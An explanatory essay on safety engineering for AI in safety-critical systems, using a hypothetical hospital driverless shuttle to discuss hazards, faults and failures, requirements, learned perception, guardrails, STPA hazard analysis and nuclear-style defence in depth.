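# Defence in depth for AI in safety-critical systems, and what "levels of safety" can mean

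## Hazards, failures and learned components

A safety-critical system is one whose malfunction can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include aircraft flight controls, railway signals, nuclear shutdown systems and infusion pumps. Engineers protect people from such systems partly by building them well and partly by defence in depth, which means using successive safeguards so that harm follows only if all of them fail. Both practices were developed for machinery and software whose workings somebody could describe in full. Many newer systems also contain a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a programmer's rules. Such a component can recognise a cyclist in a camera image, but its failures are much harder to predict.

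Engineers and regulators also use "level of safety" to mean different things: how much a safeguard must reduce a risk, how rigorously a team must develop that safeguard, how much danger a society will tolerate, or how much harm an AI model could enable. Discussing these levels requires terms for what can go wrong, and most of those terms are older than machine learning.

### The shuttle

An imaginary hospital runs a driverless shuttle between its car park, wards and outpatient clinic. The shuttle has eight seats, travels at up to 20 km/h and shares the campus roads with people on foot, many of them old, ill or in a hurry. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) scan the surroundings. A learned perception component turns their data into a picture of the scene that shows where the road runs, what is on it, which objects are people and where they are heading.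 The planner, a conventional program, uses this picture to choose an action, such as slowing down or pulling out around a parked van, and sends commands to the motor, steering and brakes. A remote supervisor in a control room monitors the shuttle by radio and can order it to stop.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call such a picture the local model. They distinguish it from the domain model, which describes how things behave, such as how far a vehicle rolls while braking or how fast a person walks. If the local model is wrong, the shuttle can hit somebody even when the planner's arithmetic is faultless.

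The hospital's shuttle has an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to work. It covers the mapped campus roads, speeds up to 20 km/h, daylight or street lighting, dry weather or light rain, and the usual campus traffic of pedestrians, vans and ambulances. Snow, dense fog and the public road beyond the gate are outside it. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, argue that traditional safety engineering always works within a context of this kind. They point out that the same humanoid robot poses different risks in a care home, where it touches frail people who move unpredictably, than in a factory, where the people in danger are likely to be the maintenance staff.

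### Harm, hazard and risk

For the shuttle, harm mainly means injury to its passengers or to others on the road. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, notes that system safety has traditionally dealt with physical damage, to people first and then to property, and that it has more recently included psychological and environmental damage.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as the shuttle moving towards a person it has not detected. The hazard can pass without injury if the person steps aside or the shuttle turns away first. *Safety*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning, therefore treats a hazard as necessary but not sufficient for an accident. A designer can prevent the hazard of driving into fog too fast to stop within the range of the sensors, but fog itself is not a hazard because no designer can abolish it.

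Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, usually by multiplying them. A hazard that causes one bruise a year and a hazard that causes one death in a thousand years carry equal risk if a death counts as a thousand bruises. Few people would accept that weighting, and Habli, who gives the product formula, also calls risk a social construct. He defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI, so a shuttle that is safe in this sense may still have an accident.

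### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which people use almost interchangeably in everyday speech. The standard definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error.

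Suppose the shuttle's training data contained almost no wheelchair users with blankets over their legs. That gap is a fault, and it stays dormant until such a person crosses the road and the perception system records them in the local model as a parked trolley. The incorrect record is an error. If the planner then predicts that the trolley will stay where it is, and the shuttle does not give way, the shuttle has failed. Many errors do not lead to a failure, because the next camera image may correct the label or the person may already be clear of the path. The chain from fault to error to failure repeats at every scale, because the failure of a component is a fault in the larger system that contains it.

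In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle in Arizona. Bloomfield and Rushby report that the car's radar registered her as a vehicle 5.6 seconds before impact. The label then alternated between "other" and "vehicle" before changing to "bicycle", "unknown" and "bicycle" again. Because the label kept changing, the tracking software never worked out a path for her. The fault here was the poor method of combining the sensors, the error was the unstable label, and the failure was that the car drove on.

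Engineers also distinguish random hardware failures from systematic ones. A lidar's laser burning out through wear is a random failure. A manufacturer with thousands of units in service can estimate how often this happens, but not when a particular laser will fail. A systematic failure results from a mistake in the requirements, design, program or training, and it occurs in every copy of the product whenever the same conditions arise. A spare laser therefore helps when the first burns out, but a second copy of a flawed program would fail in the same way as the original.

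Perception mistakes count as systematic failures, because the same trained network will normally give the same answer when given the same image. They look random because they occur in a few images among thousands and developers report them as rates, but the randomness comes from which scenes the shuttle encounters. An error rate measured on one campus therefore may not hold on another.

### Safety and reliability

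Avizienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, so a system can have one without the other.

Suppose the hospital required the shuttle to brake for anybody on the roadway and otherwise run at 20 km/h. For a year every part works as intended. Then a patient steps out from behind a parked ambulance, five metres ahead. At 20 km/h the shuttle covers 5.6 metres a second. If it takes half a second to react and then slows by 3 metres per second every second, it needs 2.8 metres plus 5.1 metres to stop, about eight in all. It brakes as required but hits the patient. At 10 km/h the same brakes would have stopped it in under three metres. No part failed, but whoever wrote the requirement had not thought about people who are about to step onto the roadway. McDermid and colleagues describe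 how the car industry, which had long assumed that a vehicle working as intended was safe, now examines such cases under the heading "safety of the intended function".

A column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, blames nearly all software-related accidents on requirements. Its writer, a safety engineer with nearly 40 years' experience, has studied hundreds of these accidents and knows of none in which programmers incorrectly implemented a correct, complete and safe requirement. One of the column's examples is the Ariane 4 rocket's navigation software, which was safe in that rocket but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in Ariane 5. The claim about requirements is probably too strong. It rests on one person's cases, and almost any programming mistake can be blamed on an incomplete requirement if "complete" is defined broadly enough. Learned components also weaken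 the claim, since Bloomfield and Rushby consider current ones unreliable enough to be a significant source of failure themselves. The column is still right to warn that software can work as specified and be unsafe.

A shuttle with a loose sensor connector might trip its self-test five times a day, each time braking gently to a halt and leaving its passengers to walk. The shuttle is very unreliable, but it has hurt nobody. Bloomfield and Rushby classify failures as safe or unsafe by their consequences, and give a train coming to a halt as an example of a safe failure. Whether halting is safe depends on where the vehicle stops. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis obstructed emergency responders, and a shuttle that stalls across a hospital's ambulance entrance could do harm without touching anyone.

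More reliability can make a system less safe. The textbook chapter *Safety* borrows an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, it may do so at a higher pressure and more violently. A thinner tank with a relief valve can protect people better.

### Requirements and specifications

The patient behind the ambulance was harmed by a bad requirement. A good requirement can also be lost or changed on its way into the machine's design. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) defines a requirement as a relationship that people want to hold in the world, and a specification as a description of what the machine must do, at its boundary with the world, to bring that relationship about.

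Their example is a turnstile at a zoo. The zoo requires that nobody enter without paying. But the small computer that controls the turnstile cannot detect an entry, and it cannot make a visitor insert a coin. It can register coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock. To get from what the zoo wants to what the computer can do, the engineer relies on facts about the turnstile: a visitor must push the barrier before entering, and a locked barrier does not move. The specification then states when to lock and when to unlock. Jackson (2006) wrote the relation as a formula:

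S, W ⊨ R

The specification S, together with the properties W that the world has anyway, must guarantee the requirement R.

For the shuttle, R is that it does not run into people. S might be that the planner orders full braking whenever the local model contains a person within eight metres of the vehicle, on or near its path. W includes the grip of the road. If wet leaves halve the braking, the shuttle needs about thirteen metres to stop, so it can satisfy S and still violate R.

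W also has to include the much less tractable assumption that the local model shows a person wherever there is one. Jackson and Zave allow a specification to mention only what the machine shares with its surroundings, such as coins and pushes for the turnstile. The shuttle shares light and laser echoes with the road, not people, so a full specification would have to state which patterns of light and echoes indicate a person.

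### What learning changes

Nobody can write a full specification of what a person looks like. A rule such as "stands upright on two legs" would miss someone in a wheelchair, someone under a sheet on a bed that a porter is pushing, a child half hidden by a pushchair and a visitor bending to tie a shoelace. It would also count a surgeon pictured on a poster at the shuttle stop as a person. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* that a learned model acquires its categories from training examples instead of a formal specification, so what it learns may differ from what its designers intended. Developers can close part of this gap by specifying the data, for instance by requiring a set number of images of wheelchair users, at dusk and in rain. Testers can also recognise a mistake when they see it. But neither gives a reviewer a written specification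 to check the component against beforehand.

Neural networks are also hard to inspect. In ordinary software, a reviewer can trace a braking command to the line that issues it, and that line to a requirement. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are often millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. Researchers have begun to link clusters of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby, in their 2025 revision, judge this still some way short of the understanding that a safety argument needs. Formal proof is difficult for large networks because verifying a deep network is NP-hard, which means that no known method avoids an explosive growth in computation, in the worst case, as the network grows. Mohseni and colleagues also cite an analysis by Salay and colleagues, which found that about 40 per cent of the software safety methods in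 car software standards do not apply to learned models.

Then there are scenes unlike any in the training data. Developers describe a model's accuracy by its generalisation error,

Pr [h(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) drawn from D,

the chance that the model h gives the wrong label when an image x and its true label y come at random from some distribution D. Nobody knows D in full, so developers estimate the figure on test images that they kept out of training. The estimate holds for scenes from the same source and gives no guarantee for others. An operational design domain keeps the conditions steadier, but its terms are weather, roads and speeds, whereas the network responds to pixels. A fire drill on a dry, bright morning, with fifty patients in foil blankets on the road, lies inside the shuttle's domain and perhaps outside everything in its training data. The network's own confidence score is a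 weak alarm, because in deep networks, as Mohseni and colleagues report, it does not fully represent uncertainty.

Much research aims at robustness, a property that one can at least write down. For a model f, a measure d of the difference between two images and a small limit ε:

if d(x, x′) < ε, then f(x) = f(x′)

Robustness means that small changes to an image should not change its label. Stickers on a stop sign have made classifiers misread it. But a network that labels every image "empty road" also satisfies this condition. Bloomfield and Rushby object that safety requires accurate perception, not just robustness, and that techniques that guarantee robustness have not yet scaled to a self-driving car's object detector.

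### Two perspectives

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two perspectives on how to handle a learned component like this. From the trustworthiness perspective, developers work on the component itself, through careful training, fine-tuning, internal safeguards and automated examination, until they can justify relying on it. From the dependability perspective, they place little trust in the component and protect the system around it with simpler parts, called guards, that check its behaviour and can override it. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the labels are a little arbitrary, since their field has long treated the two words as synonyms.

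Bloomfield and Rushby lean towards the dependability perspective. Assurance, the reasons and evidence that justify confidence in a safety claim, has traditionally rested on near-complete understanding of how a system works. Learned components cannot be understood that fully, so their developers cannot count on having avoided faults and should plan to tolerate them. Engineers have long treated bought-in software of uncertain origin inside critical systems in the same way. Bloomfield and Rushby also complain that work from the trustworthiness perspective often fails to assess realistically what harm is possible and how confident developers must be that it will be prevented.

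Bloomfield and Rushby themselves raise the main difficulty for their position, which is that some guards need learned perception. If an unmanned aircraft must stay inside a block of airspace, a conventional navigation system can detect whether it has strayed, so the guard needs no learning. But a guard that keeps the shuttle from running into people has to find the people, which requires learned perception. The hospital could avoid this by running the shuttle on an isolated track, an option that Bloomfield and Rushby mention for shuttle buses, but the shuttle could then no longer share the roads with everyone else and stop at any door.

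Most real designs therefore mix the two. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum of safety arguments, from those that take no credit for the learned component's good behaviour to those that take full credit for it. A plausible shuttle falls between these extremes. Its developers test perception hard on wheelchairs and hospital beds, and claim some credit for the results. They also fit a separate program that stops the vehicle for anything the lidar detects close ahead, however perception has labelled it. That program would have braked for the patient whom perception misclassified as a trolley, but it would also brake unnecessarily for steam from the laundry vent.

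## Safety as a design principle and safety as an add-on

The shuttle has a lidar program that stops it for anything close ahead. The program's code could be the same whether the hospital's engineers planned it while they were still choosing the route, speed and vehicle, or added it after settling all three, when somebody asked about pedestrians.

Safety is a design principle when hazard analysis can still change a system's concept, task and architecture. For a driverless shuttle, the concept is the choice of a driverless vehicle over, say, a covered walkway. The task is to carry people along certain roads at a certain speed, and the architecture is how sensors, programs and people share the work. Safety is an add-on when these are already fixed and the analysis can lead only to extra protection. The finished shuttle may not show which decisions were still open during the analysis.

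Suppose the hospital in the earlier example keeps the route and the 20 km/h limit, but adds a collision warning that sounds a horn when the perception system detects somebody on the path. When a patient steps out from behind an ambulance five metres ahead, the shuttle brakes no sooner and no harder than before, so it still hits her about one second after she appears, at roughly 15 km/h. In that second, a frail person has to hear the horn, understand it and get out of the way. The horn does not sound for somebody the system has mislabelled as a trolley.

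If the analysis had come before the choice of route, the hospital could have put the shuttle in a fenced lane behind the wards and limited it to 10 km/h where the lane crosses a footpath. The fence would work however the perception system classified a blanket or a wheelchair. Perception would still matter at the crossings, but the shuttle would need far less room to stop. The hospital might decide against the lane because passengers would have a slower ride and a longer walk to the clinic door. It would still have treated safety as a design principle, provided that the lane was a real option when it decided.

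Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, argues that much safety work starts too late to influence such choices. She cites a claim by Frola and Miller that 70 to 80 per cent of the decisions most critical to safety are made during early concept development. It is unclear how anyone would count such decisions, so the figure is weaker evidence than her account of what happens afterwards. In that account, designers are told only that their function is safety-critical, perhaps with a score attached, and they respond by adding redundant parts and wider margins that may not address the hazard. By the time the detailed analysis arrives, a redesign costs too much, so the review becomes a quarrel in which the designers have to defend their existing design.

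### Four principles of safe design

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has tried to state what engineers in different fields do when they design for safety. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the literature and sorted them into four categories:

- Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of containing it. A builder uses fireproof material, for example, instead of keeping flammable material cool.
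- Safety reserves are strength or distance beyond the expected need. A bridge with a safety factor of two can carry twice the greatest load it will meet in practice.
- Safe fail means that the system stays safe when it stops working as intended. A train's dead man's handle applies the brakes if the driver falls asleep.
- Procedural safeguards are measures outside the core function, such as training, audits and warning signs.

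Hansson's earlier essay *Safe Design* (2006) has a slightly different list, in which multiple independent barriers are a separate principle. It also explains why engineers need more than a calculation of risk. In decision theory, a choice involves risk when the probabilities are known, as at a roulette table. It involves uncertainty when the probabilities, or even the possible outcomes, are unknown. Möller and Hansson hold that the principles of safety engineering are better understood as ways to reduce both risk and uncertainty.

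By standard accounts, safety factors compensate for heavier loads and weaker materials than expected, imperfect theory, unknown ways of failing and human error. Engineers can often estimate probabilities for the loads and the materials. The other three amount to mistakes in the engineers' theory or in their use of it, and a calculation can hardly correct for the chance that it is wrong.

Hansson makes the same point with a ship that its builder calls unsinkable. A risk analysis gives a minute probability of sinking, and lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they were expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit them anyway, because an error in the analysis could be disastrous. Leveson describes a real error of this kind. A relief valve in a US Air Force system failed to open, but the control panel showed it as open because the indicator circuit detected the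 signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position. The operator left the second valve shut as a result, and the system exploded. An extensive quantitative analysis had rated the failure of both valves as improbable, but it left out the possibility of a wiring mistake.

Without some limit, the lifeboat argument would also support a second set of lifeboats, and a third, because any calculation may be wrong. The argument is most convincing when an error would kill many people and the extra measure does not depend on the doubtful calculation. By these criteria, it supports the shuttle's fence more strongly than it supports adding another thousand test images.

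### Counterparts in machine learning

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, applies the four categories to learned models. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, extend the proposals to surgical robots and self-driving cars. Their starting point is a gap in ordinary training, which looks for the model h with the smallest average loss over m training examples:

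(1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here L is a penalty for the difference between the model's answer h(xᵢ) and the correct answer yᵢ. The average leaves out scenes that the examples do not cover. It also usually does not weight errors by their consequences, so missing a pedestrian may count no more than missing a litter bin.

Varshney proposes making designs inherently safe by using models that people can read and inputs that are causally connected to the outcome. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a project at IBM to predict which employees would resign. Because the team had insisted on readable rules, it noticed that the model relied on contracts that obliged staff of an acquired company to stay for a fixed time, a pattern that was about to expire. But the comparison with fireproof materials is loose. Taking the hydrogen out of an airship removes the fire hazard, whereas a readable model removes only some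 causes of error, and a shuttle with readable rules can still hit someone. Explaining a neural network's decisions afterwards does not help either, because, as Varshney and Alemzadeh point out, the explanation is not the rule the network uses. In 2016 they knew of no self-driving car with an inherently safe design in this sense.

Safety reserves become a guard against the worst case. Let θ stand for something the developers do not know, such as how often the shuttle will run at dusk. R(h, θ) is the expected loss of model h under θ, and R*(θ) is the lowest that any model could achieve if θ were known. The developers then choose the h that minimises

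max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)]

Suppose network A misses 1 person in 1,000 by day and 9 at dusk, while network B misses 3 by day and 4 at dusk. The best achievable figures are 1 and 3. Network A exceeds these by at most 6 and network B by at most 2, so the rule selects B, even though A would miss fewer people overall if nine-tenths of them crossed by day. The maximum in the formula covers only the values of θ that the developers listed, which are unlikely to include the fire drill with its foil blankets, whereas extra steel in a bridge can resist a load that nobody thought of. Varshney and Alemzadeh also suggest a reserve for fairness, under which the expected harm to a protected group may not exceed, for example, 5/4 of the harm to everyone else. The hospital could set such a limit for wheelchair users.

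The counterpart of safe fail is the reject option, in which the model declines to answer and a person decides. Models usually decline when a case lies close to the boundary between two labels. This is a reasonable sign of doubt where training examples are plentiful, but where there are none, the boundary's position is close to arbitrary and the model can be wrong about cases far from it. Varshney and Alemzadeh therefore recommend that a person examine every case with a rare combination of features, as the IBM team did for an Australian employee who had gone 17 years without promotion. They note that when decisions take milliseconds, the only workable options resemble the dead man's switch. The shuttle cannot wait for a person to decide, and halting it is not always safe.

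Procedural safeguards carry over most easily, because they act on people. Varshney's examples are software that warns inexperienced users against mistakes in setting up data and tests, and open code and data that outsiders can audit. Auditors need the data as well as the code, because a learned model's behaviour depends on both, but a hospital has good reasons not to publish video of its patients.

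### Guardrails and the ranking of controls

Developers of AI models often call their protective measures guardrails. University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which announces a study of the subject, questions whether this metaphor is too simple and looks to safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk, especially from general-purpose AI. One such approach is the hierarchy of controls used in workplace safety, which ranks five kinds of measure from most to least preferred: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment.

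On the campus, a covered walkway would eliminate the shuttle's hazards, and a lighter, slower vehicle would be a substitution. The fence and the lidar program are engineering controls. Signs, staff training and the remote supervisor's instructions are administrative controls, and reflective vests for porters are protective equipment. A team that inherits a fixed vehicle and route can no longer use elimination or substitution, the top two ranks, so it has to work with the measures engineers trust least. The ranking is still only a guide, because eliminating the shuttle would leave weak patients to walk from the car park in the dark, and some would fall.

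Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a case in which a company relied on lower-ranked safety measures. In May 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing a Florida highway, and the car's driver died. Tesla stressed that drivers had to stay attentive and keep their hands on the wheel. US accident investigators found that the car's vision system was not designed to identify a crossing lorry and could not do so. They also found that the design let drivers disengage for long periods, contrary to Tesla's own guidance. Dobbe concludes that the makers should either ensure that the system detects such lorries or restrict it to situations where its errors cannot create a hazard. Such a restriction would change the system's task, whereas a warning to the driver leaves it unchanged.

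Controls also differ in whether they are inside or outside the model. Further training that makes a chatbot refuse dangerous requests changes the model itself, while a filter on its answers or a limit on which files it can open does not. This distinction is independent of whether safety is designed in or added on. A developer may hurriedly retrain a finished model the week before release, which is an add-on inside the model, or may decide which files it can open before training begins, which is a design choice outside it.

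### Leveson's hazard analysis

Hazard analysis can shape a design only if engineers can do it before much of the design exists. Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for this purpose. It is based on the view that accidents come from inadequate control of a whole system, and that broken parts are only one cause. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) includes the example of the Mars Polar Lander, an accident in which every part behaved as expected. The spacecraft's legs generated false signals as they unfolded. The engineers expected this, but the software requirements omitted it, so the software registered the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

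An analyst first lists the losses that stakeholders find unacceptable. For the shuttle, L-1 is death or injury, and L-2 is delay to an ambulance. The analyst then identifies hazards, which in STPA are conditions that will lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. H-1 could be that the shuttle moves towards a person with less distance than it needs to stop. This wording omits whether the shuttle has detected the person. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to keep causes out of hazards, because naming one cause makes it easy to overlook others.

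The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of what each person or component controls and what information comes back. Hospital managers set the route and speed limit. The remote supervisor can order the shuttle to stop or resume, the planner controls the brakes, and the perception system and wheel sensors send data to the planner. At the concept stage the diagram can be rough, but it needs at least one controller, one control action and one thing to control.

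Each command can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time, or end it too soon or too late. Take the planner's command to brake. The shuttle has stopped for a patient, who stumbles and falls just in front of it. One unsafe control action is:

*The planner stops providing the brake command while a person is lying in the shuttle's path [H-1].*

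The sentence has the five parts that Leveson and Thomas require: a source (the planner), a type (stopped too soon), a control action (braking), a context (a person lying in the path) and a link to a hazard. The context has to state the actual conditions on the road. "While the planner calculates that the road is clear" would be wrong here, because the planner's mistaken calculation is a possible cause, and causes are identified in the last step. The sentence can be reversed to give a requirement that the planner keep braking as long as anybody is in the path.

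The last step is to find scenarios that explain how the unsafe action could happen. Perception may drop the patient from the local model because a person under a coat resembles luggage. The planner's program may release the brakes after three seconds without a detected pedestrian. The supervisor may order the shuttle to resume because the camera does not show the ground by the bumper. An order may also take effect late. Leveson reports that an engineer in a B-1A bomber once commanded the weapons bay door to close while a mechanic had it blocked. The command stayed active for hours, and when the block came off, the door closed and killed a worker. The shuttle's designers could respond with orders that expire after a few seconds and with a low-mounted sensor, which is easy to include while the bodywork is still being designed.

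The analyst must keep the entry even though the lidar program would probably detect the fallen patient. Leveson and Thomas insist that an existing safeguard never justifies omitting an unsafe control action, since the safeguard may fail or prove insufficient. They also report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the accident scenarios the older methods did, and many more, at lower cost. This is a strong claim from the method's own developers, and the handbook gives few details of the comparisons. STPA can establish that perception must not lose a fallen patient, but it cannot show how often a learned perception component will do so.

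### Guardrails added after training

Leveson's case for starting early seems to count against any guardrail that a developer adds to a finished model. Set out in full, the argument would be:

1. Safety is a design principle only if hazard analysis can still change the concept, the task and the architecture.
2. Once a model has been trained, its concept, task and architecture are fixed.
3. A guardrail added after training therefore comes from an analysis that could change none of these.
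4. So guardrails added after training are never safety by design.

Premise 1 repeats the definition. The first problem is in premise 2, which considers only the model, although the whole system determines whether people are hurt. Dobbe, following Leveson, stresses that engineers cannot make an AI system safe through choices about the model alone. When the hospital buys a trained perception network, the network's weights are fixed, but the route, speed, sensors and division of work may all be open to change. Premise 2 is more plausible where the model is the whole product, as with a chatbot sold directly to the public. Even there, it fails if the developer is prepared to retrain the model or abandon the release.

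Another error in step 3 is to confuse when engineers build a guardrail with when they decide on it. The shuttle's engineers may write the lidar program last, even though they gave it its own sensor and its own line to the brakes in their first sketch of the architecture.

Guardrails are not inherently safe design, because they control a hazard without removing it. But this does not establish the conclusion, since inherently safe design is only one of the ways engineers design for safety. The safety valve on a steam boiler is a separate device that leaves the boiler under pressure, and it is one of Hansson's standard examples of safe design.

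A separately engineered guard can be the best design available. A reviewer can check a rule such as "stop if the lidar detects a solid object within eight metres" line by line, so time spent on a simple guard may improve safety more than the same time spent on the network. But how well the guard works depends on choices made elsewhere, such as the speed limit. If a patient steps out five metres ahead, this guard can prevent a collision at 10 km/h, but no guard can at 20 km/h. The guard's designers therefore need some say over the speed limit, which they have only if the analysis starts early.

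They also need to keep that influence. Hansson notes that drivers with better brakes have been found to drive faster or brake later. Hospital managers who have just paid for a lidar guard might likewise raise the speed limit to 25 km/h to shorten the timetable, and so lose the added safety.

So "never" is wrong, but the argument applies to a developer who trains a model, announces a release date and only then asks a safety team for a filter. The filter may still be worth having, as the horn would be on a shuttle already in service, but it is still an add-on because nothing the safety team found could have changed the model.

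### Models without a fixed use

A developer of general-purpose models could object that all this assumes a known task. The hospital might use one language model to answer shuttle passengers' questions, draft discharge letters and sort incoming patients by urgency. A wrong answer to a passenger is a nuisance, but sorting a patient wrongly could be fatal. The developer cannot know which jobs customers will choose, and an analyst cannot properly begin STPA until somebody can name the system's losses and hazards. On this view, the only safety work that makes sense is adding guardrails later, as uses emerge.

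Hansson raises the same difficulty for much simpler products. People climb bridges, dive off them and drop things from them onto boats, and no designer can foresee every misuse. But he also observes that a designer can often solve problems that later users can hardly solve. A hospital can restrict a language model to answering questions about the shuttle, but it cannot remove a dangerous ability the model acquired in training, and it may not know that the ability exists.

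Under this objection, part of the work therefore moves to the hospital, but it still has to be done. The hospital is the first party that knows the task, so it can do a hazard analysis while its own system can still be changed, and a guardrail it plans at that stage is part of a design. The developer is still responsible for harms that do not depend on how a particular customer uses the model, and for the decision to sell one model for every purpose. That decision was also a choice of concept, and a hazard analysis could have informed it.

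## What defence in depth is and what counts as a layer

The hospital is considering four safeguards for its shuttle: perception tested on wheelchairs, the lidar program, a speed limit and a remote supervisor. They provide defence in depth only if each one can stop or soften an accident after others have failed, and some of them may not be able to. Nuclear engineers have an elaborate scheme for arranging safeguards to do this, and chemical engineers have a set of tests for deciding which ones count as layers.

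### The five nuclear levels

Defence in depth entered nuclear safety in the 1960s and early 1970s, according to *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, 2017). Designers had begun by placing several barriers between radioactive material and the outside world. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (INSAG-10, 1996), by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains that this was not enough because nothing protected the barriers themselves. Designers therefore added levels of protection, generally three at first: wide design margins, control of abnormal operation, and engineered features to contain an accident.

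Two accidents extended the scheme. After the core melt at Three Mile Island in 1979, engineers planned for accidents worse than the ones they had designed the plant to survive. Chernobyl, in 1986, drew attention to weak regulation, safety culture and emergency planning outside the site. Yllera (2017), in *Assessment of Defence in Depth*, dates the first description of the present five levels to 1988. They have rough counterparts on the hospital campus:

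| Level | Aim | Main means in a nuclear plant | Counterpart for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Conservative design, high quality in construction and operation | A simple route, well-tested perception, maintained brakes |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control, limiting and protection systems, surveillance | Slowing down when a sensor gets dirty |
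| 3 | Control accidents within the design basis | Engineered safety features, accident procedures | Emergency braking for a person the planner has missed |
| 4 | Control severe conditions and limit their consequences | Complementary measures, accident management | A soft front, and a motor that cuts out on contact |
| 5 | Reduce the harm from a significant release of radioactive material | Off-site emergency response | The hospital's emergency team |

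The design basis is the set of accidents, such as a broken coolant pipe, that designers choose in advance and build the plant to withstand. Prevention has priority because a plant close to its normal state behaves more predictably than a damaged one. The IAEA's design standard, *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (SSR-2/1), requires level 1, or at most level 2, to be able, as far as is practicable, to stop any failure likely to occur during the plant's lifetime.

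The IAEA also gives indicative frequencies. Disturbances that a plant should handle easily happen more than once in 100 years of a reactor's operation. Design-basis accidents happen between once in 100 years and once in a million years, and accidents in which the core melts should be rarer still.

The comparison between the shuttle and a reactor is weakest at level 4. The IAEA notes that most reactor accidents develop slowly enough for staff to work out what is wrong and restore a lost function, if necessary with equipment meant for something else. When the patient steps out from behind the ambulance, there is only about a second to react. A shuttle therefore has to get most of its protection from levels 1 to 3 and from any protective features built into its bodywork.

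### Barriers, spare parts and Swiss cheese

A level of defence is different from a barrier. A water-cooled reactor typically has four barriers: the fuel material, the cladding around it, the boundary of the coolant system and the containment. The levels consist of everything that keeps these barriers intact or limits the damage when they break. A shutdown system, for example, helps protect all four barriers, although it holds back no radioactive material itself. Similarly, the shuttle's lidar program protects people without being a barrier like the fence along the lane.

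Redundancy means using more than one component for the same job. Reactors commonly use four sensors to detect low water, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*. With several sensors, staff can test the system while the reactor runs, and one faulty sensor does not cause a needless shutdown. But the four sensors belong to one layer, because they all serve the same shutdown function. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* draws this distinction for the physical protection of nuclear sites. Successive fences and alarms detect or delay an intruder, but they are useless unless somebody responds, so adding more of them mainly provides redundancy within those two functions. Redundant equipment can also fail together from a shared cause, which the IAEA considers the most plausible way for a plant to lose functions such as core cooling.

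Many people know defence in depth through the Swiss cheese model of the psychologist James Reason. He pictured an organisation's defences as slices of cheese whose holes open, close and move. An accident happens when the holes in every slice line up for a moment. Some holes are mistakes made at the time, and others are earlier decisions, such as a cut in the maintenance budget. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the model as a combination of defence in depth and diversity, where layers are built by different methods so that they fail on different occasions. The model is useful after an accident because it helps investigators look beyond the last person who made a mistake. It is less useful to a designer because it has no test for what counts as a slice and no way to estimate how often the holes line up.

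In computer security, defence in depth usually means stacking controls such as firewalls, access restrictions and monitoring against an intruder. Unlike in reactor safety, the threat is someone who can study the controls, try each one repeatedly and keep whatever works. A failure rate measured in ordinary conditions is therefore a poor guide to how the controls will perform under attack. For example, how often a driverless shuttle fails on wet leaves doesn't show how often it would fail if someone used stickers to search for its blind spot.

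### Control, limitation and shutdown

Bloomfield and Rushby describe three systems that usually protect a nuclear power plant in succession. The control system continuously monitors the plant's measurements and adjusts the plant to run efficiently and safely. If the plant drifts towards the edge of its safe range, the limitation system intervenes and keeps it running. The IAEA's examples of limitation systems act on reactor power and on the coolant's pressure, temperature or level. If the drift continues, the shutdown system stops the reactor.

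Suppose coolant normally leaves a reactor at 300 °C and damage becomes possible at 340 °C. The control system makes small corrections around 300 °C. At 310 °C the limitation system reduces power, and at 320 °C the shutdown system inserts the control rods. Inserting the rods takes a few seconds, so shutdown is set to start 20 °C below the temperature at which damage becomes possible. In US reactors, automatic protection has to correct the situation before the plant exceeds a safety limit, according to the NRC's *Limiting safety system settings*.

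The shutdown system can be much simpler than the control system because its task is simpler. Bloomfield and Rushby point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity are enough to monitor the state of a reactor core. A guard that uses these measurements doesn't need a detailed model of what is happening inside the core.

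The safety claim rests only on the shutdown system. Suppose that the plant drifts out of its normal range ten times a year, that the limitation system corrects nine of these cases, and that the shutdown system fails once in 10,000 demands. The plant then has an uncontrolled accident about once in 10,000 years. A cautious analyst gives the limitation system no credit, assumes ten demands a year on the shutdown system, and estimates one accident in 1,000 years. If that rate is acceptable, nobody has to prove that the limitation system works. The operator still wants a limitation system because it avoids emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

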